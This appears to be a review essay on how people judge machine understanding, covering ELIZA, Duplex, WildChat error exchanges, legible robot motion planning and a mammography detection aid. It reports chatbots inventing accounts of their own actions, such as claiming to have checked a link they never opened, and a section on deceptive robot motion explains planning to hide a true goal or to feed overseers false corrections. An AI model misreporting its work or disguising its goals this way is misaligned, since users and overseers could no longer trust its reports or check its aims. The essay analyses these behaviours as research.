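Turing's test and Weizenbaum's verdict on ELIZA rest on different evidence. In the test, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers alone. Suchman recounts that Turing dismissed the objection that a machine might succeed by means quite unlike human thought. For Weizenbaum, how ELIZA produced its answers was decisive, even though there were stories of people typing to it for some time believing that a colleague was at the other end.

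Turing was right that people credit one another with understanding based on what they say and do, without inspecting each other's brains. Anyone who wants a stricter standard for machines therefore needs a reason. Weizenbaum's reason was that someone who has read the DOCTOR script can predict how ELIZA will handle a new conversation, which a user who is satisfied with its replies cannot do.

The weakness of Turing's test is that a machine may pass because the questioner reads sense into its replies. *The conversational action test* (Albert, Housley and colleagues, 2025) discusses an extreme case, Lenny, a telephone program for wasting telemarketers' time. Lenny has no speech recognition. It waits until the caller stops talking and plays the next of 16 recordings in an elderly man's voice. In some of them the man reports trouble on the line ("hello? are you there?"), which gets the caller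 to start again. Callers regularly take Lenny for a person, because normally only a person would answer the phone and pause in the right places.

Weizenbaum's approach has the opposite weakness, because it needs a mechanism that someone can read. ELIZA's script was short enough to print. The developers of a language model can say in general terms that it predicts the next piece of text, but this is equally true of its good and bad answers, so a user cannot learn from it which questions the model will get wrong.

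### Testing the actions in a telephone call

Albert and colleagues suggest examining what a machine does at each point in a conversation instead of asking a judge for a verdict. They use conversation analysis, a method that Harvey Sacks and others developed out of ethnomethodology, in which researchers study recordings turn by turn. In their Conversational Action Test, researchers choose a setting and use recordings to establish how people carry out particular actions there. They then check whether the machine carries out the same actions competently, and whether the other party treats it as competent.

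Their example was Duplex, a Google system that phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. Google launched it in 2018 and has since withdrawn it. They transcribed five complete calls and several fragments, and compared them with large collections of recorded calls between people, including calls to doctors, vets and universities.

Duplex handled the openings well. It returned the greeting and gave its reason for calling at the point where human callers do. If a call began awkwardly, it said "Hello?", which led the other person to greet it again. Albert and colleagues found that it also tended to say "um" just before giving its reason, as people do, although Google's engineers had described such sounds as a way to cover processing delays.

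Duplex handled repair less smoothly. When someone asked "Sorry, what day?", it gave the day but also repeated the date. In another call, it asked for a table on Wednesday the seventh, and the person at the restaurant asked, "For seven people?" A human caller would probably have noticed that the person had mistaken the date for the party size. Duplex replied that the booking was for four people, and the person then had to ask when it was for. The repair succeeded in the minimal sense that the call continued, but the person did the more precise part of it.

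Like Turing's, this test considers only conduct. Unlike a judge's verdict, it shows which party kept the conversation on track. The evidence about Duplex is limited. Google had published most of the recordings to promote or document the system, and seems to have edited them. Press reports also revealed that human staff made up to a quarter of the calls, so the researchers had to assume which calls were automated. Duplex also predates the language models behind current chatbots, which respond to corrections far more fluently.

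### When users ask a chatbot to account for its errors

Fluency brings a different difficulty. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, examined what happens when users catch a chatbot in an error and keep asking about it. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges that users agreed to share between April 2023 and April 2024. The chatbots ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Erdal narrowed the collection to 97,729 conversations, mostly by keeping only those that were in English, had at least six turns and contained no computer code. Searches within these led to 24 in which a user pursued an error over several turns, and Erdal analysed six in detail. Users responded to errors in four main ways:

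- *They contradicted the chatbot.* One user had asked about the asteroid Perdix and queried whether its number was 8758, not 11195.
- *They asked for something they already knew.* After several wrong claims about a hymn, one user challenged the chatbot to produce the lyrics.
- *They suggested an explanation and asked the chatbot to confirm it.* The user with the asteroid question asked, "did you hallucinate?"
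- *They complained.* The title of the study comes from a user who had just received a third dead link to a laptop support page.

The chatbot fitted its replies to the users' challenges. It answered the complaint about the links by suggesting that the page might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. When another user asked whether it had made up some websites, it replied "You got me there!" and confessed. The user told it off and left, apparently persuaded that it had lied on purpose. Erdal calls this "performative accountability", meaning that the chatbot gives the kind of explanation the question calls for, whether or not it is true.

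When a user challenged ELIZA, it soon gave a reply that made no sense and the illusion ended, whereas a language model responds with an apology and a reason, which can strengthen the impression of competence. Erdal cites an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which ChatGPT said that 9791 was not a prime number. When asked if it was sure, it apologised and correctly said that the number was prime. When asked again, it apologised again and went back to its first answer.

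Models differ in how readily they give way. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) compares how several models respond to correction over multiple turns. Some resisted almost every correction, including justified ones, while others were easy to talk out of correct answers. Both failings are hard to spot in a single exchange, because a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell a well-founded reply from a stubborn one, or a justified retraction from mere compliance.

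Erdal's sample cannot show how common these exchanges are, because 19 of the 24 conversations came from a search for consecutive apologies, which favours cases where the chatbot backed down. The models are also old, and many current systems can open web pages, so a chatbot that says it checked a link may have done so. Other evidence of this kind is scarce. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 studies of AI in ethnomethodology and conversation analysis. According to Erdal, only two dealt with chatbots, and neither involved a language model.

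### Talking within range of a voice agent

Speech adds the problem of when to talk. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) closely analyses three excerpts from two sets of French video recordings. One set, from 2022, contains 100 encounters between museum visitors and Pepper, a humanoid robot with scripted replies. The other, from 2025, contains 11 interactions with ChatGPT's voice mode, recorded while people did other things, such as playing cards.

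The two systems differed greatly in what they could say, but they took turns in much the same way. Each waited for a silence and then responded to whatever speech it had detected. The two systems picked up almost everything and could not tell which words were meant for them, whereas the copier could not detect its users' speech at all. OpenAI had not published how ChatGPT took turns, so the researchers inferred the details from OpenAI's documentation for developers.

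People adapted by hiding some of their exchanges from the machine. At one card table, a beginner, Cédric, asked ChatGPT how many cards each player should get. Before it answered, his friend Guillaume held up three fingers and mouthed "trois". ChatGPT then said ten. Another player whispered "ten cards?" and Guillaume held up three fingers again. Cédric told ChatGPT that they would rather play with three, and it replied that three was perfect. The player who had whispered smiled and gave a barely audible laugh. Rudaz and colleagues call these hidden exchanges "aside sequences".

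In the museum recordings, one visitor had to say goodbye to Pepper three times. Pepper treated the last goodbye as the start of a new conversation and said hello. By then, he and his companion had stopped responding to it and were leaving.

These people spoke to the machines as partners in conversation while keeping careful track of what the machines could detect. Their behaviour is hard to reconcile with Weizenbaum's talk of delusion. It also shows how much people do to keep such encounters smooth, sometimes by giving less accurate answers. Erdal describes a study by Stommel and colleagues in which Pepper asked older people questions from a health questionnaire. All 36 interviews included misunderstandings. One person answered "ten" on a scale from nought to ten, and Pepper recorded "naught". When Pepper asked again, the person said "nine", which was less accurate but got the interview moving.

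Better timing could remove some of this work. Researchers have built systems that use wording and intonation to predict the end of a speaker's turn, but Rudaz and colleagues found almost none in commercial products in 2025.

### Is it real conversation?

Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, argues that talking with a language model is real conversation, not a simulation of it. A computer that multiplies two numbers has really multiplied them, and a chess program really plays chess, whereas a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Denis groups conversation with multiplication and chess because it consists of addressing someone, responding, taking up what the other has said, objecting and revising. A book can change a reader's mind, but it can't respond to the reader. If a model objects to a researcher's hypothesis and then reformulates its objection when the researcher challenges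 it, each of those steps has really happened.

Denis takes seriously the objection that people who make assertions commit themselves to them and can be held responsible for them, whereas a model can produce a promise without being bound by it. He therefore distinguishes interactional reciprocity, in which each contribution shapes the next, from normative reciprocity, which involves commitment and responsibility. Models take part in the first, but nothing in the exchange shows that they have the second. He concludes that the conversation is real but asymmetrical.

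Suchman instead located the asymmetry in the unequal means that people and machines have of making sense of their situation. She contrasted this with the inequality between doctors and patients, who can always fall back on ordinary conversation, which both have mastered. The asymmetry she described depends on what a machine can detect, interpret and repair, so better machines can reduce it. They have reduced it a great deal in typed conversation, because a chatbot receives every word the user sends and can usually respond to a correction, but it was still obvious at the card table.

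Denis argues convincingly that a machine's lack of consciousness does not by itself make a conversation a pretence. But his criteria are easy to meet. The exchange that ended in a false confession meets them, because the model took up the accusation and the user's view changed as a result. Denis accepts this kind of consequence, saying that a conversation can be real even when what it produces is wrong. Calling the exchange real therefore does not answer Suchman's question of whether the two parties can discover that they have misunderstood each other.

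### What a sense of being understood is evidence of

When a user feels that a machine has understood them, its replies have at least fitted the conversation well enough for the user to continue. That is enough for some purposes. A person who thinks more clearly after typing out a worry has gained something, even from a program like ELIZA.

The feeling of being understood is weak evidence about the machine because it arises under such different conditions. Garfinkel's students had it with random answers, ELIZA's users had it with templates, and people also have it with language models that can do far more than either. A better indication is how the machine handles a task that requires something the user cannot supply. It might have to correct one specific misunderstanding and leave the rest alone, keep to a right answer under pressure, or write a program, which won't run if it is faulty, however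 generously the user interprets it.

Success at such tasks shows ability, but it does not show that the machine's explanations of itself are true. The explanation given to the user with the dead links made sense, since web pages do move, and nothing in the conversation revealed that it was false. Erdal could tell only by knowing how the system worked and that it had never opened the page.

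## Robots that move so that people can tell their goal

People read sense into a robot's movements much as they do into a chatbot's replies, and some roboticists have tried to plan for this. If a planner, the software that works out what a robot will do, can estimate what a person will conclude from a movement, it can choose the movement that leads to the right conclusion. The planner can then maximise Suchman's "intelligible to others" as a quantity.

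### Guessing the goal partway through

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) expressed this mathematically in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. They imagined a person watching a robot's hand reach for one of several objects, and assumed that the person expects the hand to move efficiently, an expectation psychologists call the principle of rational action. People can use it to infer a goal from an action or to predict an action from a goal. Someone who sees a colleague pouring beans into a grinder guesses that she wants coffee, and someone who knows she wants coffee expects her to pour the beans.

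For each possible goal, the observer in the model works out how far out of its way the hand would have gone if that were the goal. This extra cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cheapest way to make the whole trip. The more extra cost a goal would imply, the less probable it is. In a longer version of the work, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derive a formula that amounts to this:

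P(goal, given the path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

P(goal) on the right is the probability the observer gave the goal before the hand moved. The function exp(−x) equals 1 when x is 0 and shrinks quickly as x grows. The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), with object A at (−3, 4) and object B at (3, 4), both 5 units away. Cost is the length of the path, and the observer initially considers the two objects equally likely goals. The hand heads straight for A. Halfway there, at (−1.5, 2), it has made no detour if it is going to A. If it is going to B, it still has 4.92 units to travel, so the whole trip would be 7.42 units, 2.42 longer than the straight path. Since exp(0) is 1 and exp(−2.42) is about 0.09, the observer gives A a probability of 1 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.92.

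If the hand instead bends outwards through (−2.5, 2) on its way to A, its path is about 5.26 long, 5 per cent longer than the straight path. The detour adds 0.26 to the distance to A, but going through the same point would add 4.05 to the distance to B, so the observer's probability for A rises from 0.92 to about 0.98. Part of this gain arises because the hand has travelled further by the time it reaches that point. After 2.5 units of travel, A's probability is 0.92 on the straight path and 0.95 on the bent one.

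These probabilities depend on how strictly the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. If every cost in the example were doubled, even the straight path would give A a probability of 0.99. A designer has to set this scale, ideally by fitting it to real people's judgements.

### Legible, explicable and predictable

Behaviour is legible when it lets an observer infer the goal early. Dragan and Srinivasa score a path by averaging the probability of the true goal along it, with more weight on the early part. Researchers who plan whole tasks, such as a round of deliveries, also ask whether behaviour is explicable (it matches what the observer expected) and predictable (the observer can foresee the rest). *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for all three, which are described in words in the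 table.

| Property | What the observer has in mind | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Several possible goals | Maximises P(true goal, given the behaviour so far) |
| Explicable | One idea of the robot and its task, perhaps mistaken | Minimises the distance between the behaviour and the nearest behaviour the observer expected |
| Predictable | A correct idea of the robot and its task | Maximises P(rest of the behaviour, given its beginning) |

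Dragan and Srinivasa call a path "predictable" if people who knew the goal would expect it. This meaning is closer to "explicable" in the table. In the worked example, the predictable path is the straight one. An observer who already knows that the hand is going to A learns nothing from the bend and may find it odd. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. People write carefully for others, but their friends would be surprised to find a diary written with the same care.

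Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) show in *Explicability?* that explicability and predictability can also each occur without the other. If two routes to a door are equally short, both are explicable, but the observer can't predict which one the robot will take. A robot with a protruding arm may take a roundabout route to avoid hitting a wall. An observer wouldn't have expected that route, but may be able to predict the rest of it once the robot has set off.

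Legibility can also conflict with explicability. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot that can move left, right and down on a grid, but not up. Its manager thinks it is going to fetch either coffee or mail. To show that its goal is the coffee, the robot moves down until it can no longer reach the mail. This is enough to identify the goal under the legibility formula, but there is also a bin nearby, and the manager may wonder whether the robot is emptying the rubbish or doing something she has never heard of.

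### Filling tea orders with a robot

Legible motion has helped people do a task with a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues asked 18 people to fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup and the participant collected the matching ingredients, so it helped to work out early which cup the robot was reaching for. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: legible, direct, and "functional", which reached the cup without collisions but ignored how the motion looked to an observer.

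The main test was an order for which the possible cups stood close together. Participants identified the right cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with direct motion. Seventeen of the 18 were faster, and 12 preferred legible motion to both direct and functional motion. Completing the whole order did not take significantly less time, and recordings showed that some people who had guessed correctly looked back at the arm to make sure. Functional motion was slowest, though the researchers had chosen the least legible of several paths the planner produced.

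The participants' impressions were less reliable than their timings. They tended to rate the legible motion as the one they would have expected, and some called the shorter, direct path inefficient. But when 16 people in an online follow-up were asked only which motion matched their expectations, they chose the direct one about 70 per cent of the time. Some participants in the main study also saw intentions in the functional motion. One complained that the robot "tricked me", and another thought it had been searching before it chose a cup. The planner had found these paths by trying out random arm positions, so the participants were reading meaning into randomness, as Garfinkel's students did with random answers. This tendency cannot explain why they identified the right cup sooner with legible motion.

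An earlier online experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, with 432 participants, found smaller benefits. Participants watched a video of a moving dot, a robot called HERB or a human arm, and stopped it when they thought they knew the goal. On a scale that rewarded early correct answers, legible motion scored 6.75 and direct motion 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The type of motion explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

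In that experiment, people expected the dot and the human arm to move directly, but not HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for a bottle, they got five different answers, and no single cost formula would have matched them all. One person thought HERB's big hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object, another that it could move only one joint at a time, and a third that it would grasp the bottle from above.

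### The limits of exaggeration

The formula assigns probabilities only to the goals on its list. If the hand in the worked example swung out as far as (−6, 2) before turning to A, the path would be almost twice as long as the straight one, but the formula would still give A a probability above 0.99. A person would more likely wonder whether the robot was going for either object.

Dragan and Srinivasa found signs of this with the moving dot. Exaggerating its path at first helped people recognise the goal sooner, but beyond a certain point, more exaggeration brought no further gain. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of a very exaggerated path were more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore confine the planner to a "trust region" of paths that are not too inefficient.

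Sreedharan and colleagues build this doubt into their model of the observer by adding a hypothesis that the observer is wrong about the robot altogether. This hypothesis gives every possible behaviour the same small likelihood. The less the observer has to rely on it, the more explicable the behaviour. The table below adds such a hypothesis, "something else", to the worked example. It has an arbitrary weight of 0.05, while A and B keep their weights of exp(−extra cost).

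| Path to A passes through | Length | Probability of A, if only A and B are possible | Probability of A, if "something else" is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, 2), straight | 5.00 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| (−2.5, 2) | 5.26 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| (−6, 2) | 9.93 | Above 0.99 | 0.13 |

A slight bend still helps, but the wide swing now makes the observer think the robot is probably doing something else. This result fits the experiment better and limits exaggeration without a separate rule.

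### Changing the plan or correcting the observer

When a robot carries out a whole task, an observer may be wrong about the facts as well as the goal. A rescue robot inside a damaged building can detect that rubble has blocked a corridor, while the commander outside is still using the old map. The robot's best route then looks foolish to her. Subbarao Kambhampati, who has since criticised treating a language model's written reasoning as an explanation, has worked with colleagues on two remedies.

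In explicable planning, the robot takes a route that looks sensible on the commander's map:

cost of the route on her map ≈ cost of the best route on her map

Such a route may be expensive for the robot, or impossible if it runs through the rubble. The alternative is model reconciliation, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, proposed after criticising earlier programs for explaining plans only in their own terms, as a "soliloquy". The robot keeps its route and tells the commander enough about the building to make that route the best one on her map too:

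cost of the robot's route on the corrected map = cost of the best route on the corrected map

If the maps differ in ten places and only two affect the choice of route, the shortest complete explanation mentions just those two. A robot that explains itself this way fits the explanation to the listener, as Suchman's human coach did. But short explanations can cause problems on a longer mission, because a later one can make a route that the robot has already explained look wrong again. Longer explanations can prevent this.

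Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a paper with the same main title, tested the idea with people. They first asked 22 participants to play the robot and justify routes by marking changes on a teammate's map. In the group with no limit on what they could mark, most participants showed every difference, and many also added written comments. In the group that had to use as little information as possible, most gave the short, complete kind of explanation that the algorithm produces. Participants were more sure that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

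In a second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations mostly judged correctly.

The robot's most efficient routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 map corrections to explain. Routes that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections, but their average cost was 16. Compromise routes averaged a cost of 8.5 and one correction. These averages come partly from different maps, so they give only a rough idea of how much efficiency the robot loses by meeting expectations.

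People still asked for an explanation of about a third of the routes that already looked best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. The formulas assume that people can always find the best route. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that they may not, but studies it cites have found the resulting explanations useful in many situations.

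### Legible plans from ordinary planners

Dragan's formulas suit the smooth path of an arm, and planning a legible sequence of separate actions has often required special software. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, offer a way to do it with standard planners:

1. The planner produces up to 200 different plans for the robot's true goal.
2. The program translates each plan into the observer's terms, leaving out whatever the observer cannot see or does not know.
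3. After each step of a plan, it estimates which goal the observer would infer. For every possible goal, it compares the cheapest plan with the cheapest plan that includes the steps so far.
4. It picks the plan that reveals the true goal best, after subtracting a penalty for length.

They illustrate this with another rescue robot, whose commander has a map without obstacles and could think the robot is heading for any of the rooms. The legible route stays away from the other rooms, even though this means crossing obstacles that only the robot knows about.

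Persiani and Hellström also ran the method on nine standard planning problems, with ten versions of each and four possible goals. In a delivery problem with no penalty for length, the chosen plans scored about three times as high for legibility as the shortest plans, but were more than three times as long. With a light penalty, they scored 1.4 times as high and were 17 per cent longer. In a block-stacking problem, the unpenalised plans were over six times as long as necessary, because repeating some actions in a loop kept raising the score. The legibility gains also depended on what the observer could see, and in the delivery problem they almost disappeared when 80 per cent of the details were hidden.

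The study had no human participants. The same mathematical model of an observer was used to help choose the plans and then to score them, so the results show only what a robot gives up to be legible according to that model. It is doubtful that a person would learn anything from watching a robot move blocks in a loop, given how Dragan and Srinivasa's viewers reacted to exaggeration.

### When the robot is wrong about the person

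None of these methods requires the observer to look inside the robot. A commander can watch a route or read a corrected map without technical training. A plan drives these robots, so it does not matter here that Suchman rejected plans as the cause of human action.

The weak point is the robot's idea of the observer, which can be wrong. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes the "mental model" as the version of the problem that the agent believes the user has in mind. The original method of model reconciliation assumed that the robot already knew this version, according to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which still treats the approach as a recurring theme in the field. If the commander has heard about the rubble by radio but wrongly thinks the robot can't climb stairs, an explanation about the rubble will be true but will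 leave her as puzzled as before. The copier failed its users in a similar way when it assumed that they were following its plan.

One reply is that robots can learn what people expect. In work that Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues review, people rated or labelled a robot's behaviour and a program learned from their responses. But expectations about whole tasks vary so much that a model learned from a crowd may not suit a particular person. Another option is to teach people how the robot moves. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa found that people predicted a robot's movements significantly better after seeing demonstrations, but the size of the improvement depended on how natural the movements were.

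Conversation offers a third possibility, since the commander could say that the stairs puzzle her. Participants in the rescue game could ask for an explanation or skip to the next map, but they could not say what they had not understood. The method made behaviour intelligible in advance but did not provide for repair, the fixing of misunderstandings when they occur.

### Intelligible behaviour can be staged

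A robot can use the same kind of planning to hide its goal. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) used the same observer formula but had the planner minimise the probability of the true goal. In the worked example, a hand bound for A could first go to (1.5, 2), halfway to B, where the observer would give A a probability of only 0.08. It could then cross to A, travelling 7.42 units in total. Or it could go straight up the middle to (0, 2), where the observer would give A a probability of 0.5, and then to A, travelling 5.61 units in total. In an online test with 313 people, feinting towards the wrong object deceived more of them than staying ambiguous did.

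The researchers then had 12 people try to snatch a bottle before the robot could grab it. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds and feinted in the third round. Participants knew they had misread the movement, but seven thought the trick was intentional and five did not. Three of those five attributed the movement to the arm's mechanics, and one of them said that the arm had to stretch out. Participants trusted the robot less afterwards.

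Motion that looks normal can also hide a goal. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues point out that an agent can meet an observer's expectations while pursuing another goal, provided the same actions serve both. A delivery robot could take the route everyone expects and photograph the offices as it passes. Model reconciliation is open to similar abuse. The published method takes its corrections from the robot's own model, but a false report of rubble could make a bad route look good on the commander's map.

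Part of the objection would also apply to people, who shape their actions for others to see, as the woman in the bus queue does. Legible motion is a display of this sort, and it is truthful if the planner maximises the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's real goal. Dragan and colleagues add that a robot able to measure deception can avoid deceiving people by accident. The planner in the tea experiment could have rejected misleading paths if it had scored its paths for legibility.

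Repetition also limits deception. If a robot choosing between two bottles always feints towards the wrong one, people soon learn to go for the other. Dragan and colleagues calculate that in a repeated game like this, the robot's best strategy is to mislead at random half the time. An opponent can then learn nothing from its movements, so the opponent is no longer confidently wrong, but the goal stays hidden. People can learn from repetition only if they find out what the robot was after. They can see which bottle it grabs, but nobody would find out about the photographs in this way.

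If engineers have written a robot's goal into a planner, someone with access to the program can check that the robot is pursuing the goal its movements suggest. But if the robot's behaviour comes from a trained neural network, there may be no line of code that specifies its goal. An inspector would have to look for the goal in the network's computations, or test the robot in situations where the displayed goal and a possible hidden one would lead to different actions.

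## A mammography aid among radiologists

The robot planners' formulas assume one observer trying to guess one thing, but hospital staff watch one another work for years, write notes for colleagues, and sometimes have to defend a decision long after making it. Around the turn of the century, British researchers who drew on Garfinkel's ideas studied what happened when radiologists began using a computer aid to read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2003) reported some of this fieldwork in *'Repairing' the Machine*. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) returned to it in *Holding AI to Account* to ask what would make an AI system accountable in a hospital.

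### Two readers and a form

In the UK screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and the clinic used their assessments to decide whether to recall her for further tests. Readers used their hands as well as their eyes. They compared two views of the same breast, held a magnifying glass over specks of calcium and measured features with their fingers. Slack, Procter and colleagues add in *Suspicious Minds* that readers sometimes blanked out part of one film by laying another over it. A speck on the film might be an early sign of cancer, part of a calcified artery or a bit of talc, and its position could make it more or less suspicious.

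Everyone involved also wrote on a shared report form. The radiographer who took the images noted what the woman had said, such as that she had pain in one breast and arm, which her GP thought was muscular. On one form, the first radiologist wrote "new" and the second added "HRT related" (hormone replacement therapy). A layperson would learn very little from these notes, but the radiologists wrote them for people who read mammograms for a living.

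### Prompts without reasons

The aid in the UK clinical trial was R2 ImageChecker, a commercial product described in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005). It analysed a digitised copy of the film and printed marks, called prompts, on areas that might be abnormal, without giving reasons. The aid's designers meant prompts only as cues to look at those areas, and readers were supposed to judge for themselves what they saw. One earlier study found that the aid marked up to 90 per cent of cancers, and another counted about two false prompts per case.

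Researchers watched readers for a total of about a month, in the trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. The readers wanted to know what each prompt meant. They sometimes gave up ("I don't know why it's prompted that") but at other times found a reason. One dismissed a whole row of markers because "they're all on innocent things". Another said "the computer's marked something that I think is artefact", meaning a flaw in the image, and added that this often happened along the edge of the film.

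Procter and colleagues call this growing knowledge of the aid's habits its "biography", and they expect it to be partial and inaccurate. Radiologists can explain a shadow on a film because they know breast anatomy and how X-rays work, but they had no comparable knowledge of how the aid worked.

Teaching radiologists about the program helped only up to a point. In *Prompting in practice* (1998), Hartswood, Procter and Williams describe an earlier aid, PROMAM. One radiologist had been puzzled that it marked only one or two spots in a breast full of harmless calcifications. A little knowledge of its rules for finding clusters would have explained this. For the next trial, the researchers taught five Scottish radiologists how the program worked and when it was likely to be wrong. The radiologists could then explain some of the prompts, but one thought she could predict them only about half the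 time. The program followed fixed rules, yet it could treat two features differently when they looked the same to a radiologist. Another participant said the aid was "crying wolf" so often at the edge of the film that she sometimes gave that area only a quick glance, and worried that a real cancer might appear there one day.

### How the prompts changed decisions

In the R2 trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without the aid. On average, the aid made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data to find out why. Without the aid, readers had missed about 25 per cent of the cancers. If they had recalled every cancer that they found on their own or that the aid marked correctly, they would have missed 14 per cent.

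Instead, gains and losses cancelled out. When the aid had marked a cancer correctly, readers changed their decisions for the better 147 times and for the worse 113 times. When it had missed the cancer or marked only the wrong places, they changed them for the better 73 times and for the worse 89 times. Readers would have changed some decisions on any second reading, but the difference between the two groups of cancers was statistically significant.

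A follow-up study used more cancers that the aid had missed. Twenty readers who saw the aid's output caught 61 per cent of the cancers, while 19 comparable readers without it caught 73 per cent. The difference was largest for cancers on films with no prompts. Readers seem to have treated an unmarked film as reassurance, much as Suchman's copier users read meaning into a screen that did not change. This was often reasonable, because the aid marked most films and the unmarked ones were usually normal, but it failed for the cancers that were hardest to see. Readers also took prompts as advice. One said, "This is a case where without the prompt I'd probably let it go," and then decided to recall the woman.

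Procter and colleagues blame the aid's failure partly on its inability to explain itself. The official summary of the trial, *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (2005), suggests other causes, including too many false prompts and poor detection of subtle cancers. The trial did not test a version of the aid that gave reasons, so it cannot show how much the lack of explanations contributed to the failure.

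### Formal, situated and natural accounts

Procter and colleagues distinguish three kinds of account. A formal account, such as a set of minutes, stays the same whoever reads it. A situated account is one that someone gives to a particular person at a particular moment, perhaps because that person asked or looked puzzled, and can rephrase if it fails. The third kind, natural accountability, needs no explanation because anyone competent can see what is going on.

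| Kind | Example from the clinic | Nearest output of explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The completed report form, consulted later by someone who was not there | Accuracy figures for the whole system |
| Situated | A radiologist explaining why a marked spot is harmless, and trying again if a colleague is not convinced | A heat map or list of feature weights for one case, but only in part |
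| Natural | A reader measuring a spot with her fingers while another radiologist watches | None |

The kinds of account overlap. The form is a formal account once it is filed, but the first radiologist wrote it for the second and chose the words accordingly.

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a system's output. Feature weights show how much each input, such as a patient's age, raised or lowered the result. Procter and colleagues class heat maps with situated accounts because each map concerns one case. This classification is generous, because the map is the same for a trainee and a consultant and cannot be rephrased when either misunderstands it. In *What "counts" as explanation in social interaction?*, Albert, Buschmeier and colleagues (2023) describe explainable AI as offering "context-free, one-size-fits-all" solutions, whereas explaining between people requires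 contributions from both sides.

Heat maps also lack the concepts that radiologists use in diagnosis, as *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) points out. A map can show that the software responded to a patch of tissue, but not whether it responded to a ragged edge or a cluster of specks. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heat maps for a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Five said they fully distrusted the system, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

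Radiologists can also reject good advice because of a poor map. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes some controversial cases from a test with eight readers. In one, the system correctly classified a lesion as malignant, but seven readers thought the map highlighted the wrong region and seven kept their benign diagnosis. In another, the system incorrectly classified a lesion as malignant, and six readers rejected both the map and the diagnosis. In these two selected cases, the map did little to help readers distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

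### What colleagues take for granted

Radiologists rarely ask each other why they are holding a magnifying glass over a film, or why they mention the margin of a lesion. Procter and colleagues argue that radiologists trust each other because each assumes that the others can do the job and see the film much as they would, so only surprises need explaining. Radiologists using the aid could not assume this about it. They had to work out the reason for every prompt that mattered, including those that proved useless, and the aid added to their work.

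Garfinkel had found the same reliance on shared knowledge in the records of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s. The files lacked much seemingly important information, which made them poor records for someone compiling statistics. But staff who knew the patients, the clinic's routines and the people who had written the files could use them perfectly well.

Staff must also answer to the organisation. Procter and colleagues observed meetings in which surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and nurses planned treatment for breast cancer. The responsible clinician summarised the patient's history, the radiologist described the images, and the pathologist reported on the tissue. Then the clinician proposed a next step, alone or after discussion, and wrote it on a form while everyone was still in the room. Anyone with relevant knowledge could question a result. The meeting made each person's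 work intelligible to the others and produced a record for which the hospital, a professional body or a court could later hold them responsible.

A machine colleague would therefore have to explain its output to more people than the one at the screen. In the meeting, a nurse and a pathologist would need different explanations of the same result, and the record would need to show what the machine had produced, what the clinician made of it and why. Procter and colleagues propose turning the informal biography into a shared, searchable record of the system's past cases, with eventual diagnoses and staff comments. A radiologist who doubted a prompt could look up similar cases, and finding none would be a reason for caution.

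They doubt that any AI system could fully replace a colleague when people leave things unsaid, though they believe researchers could observe some of this unspoken knowledge and build it in. Language models have since learned a lot of it from text. A current model can probably explain why "new" matters on a screening form, but it has no history with the people in the room.

### Experiments with clinicians

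Clinicians generally want explanations. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, 88 per cent of whom thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations, so their preference does not prove that explanations help.

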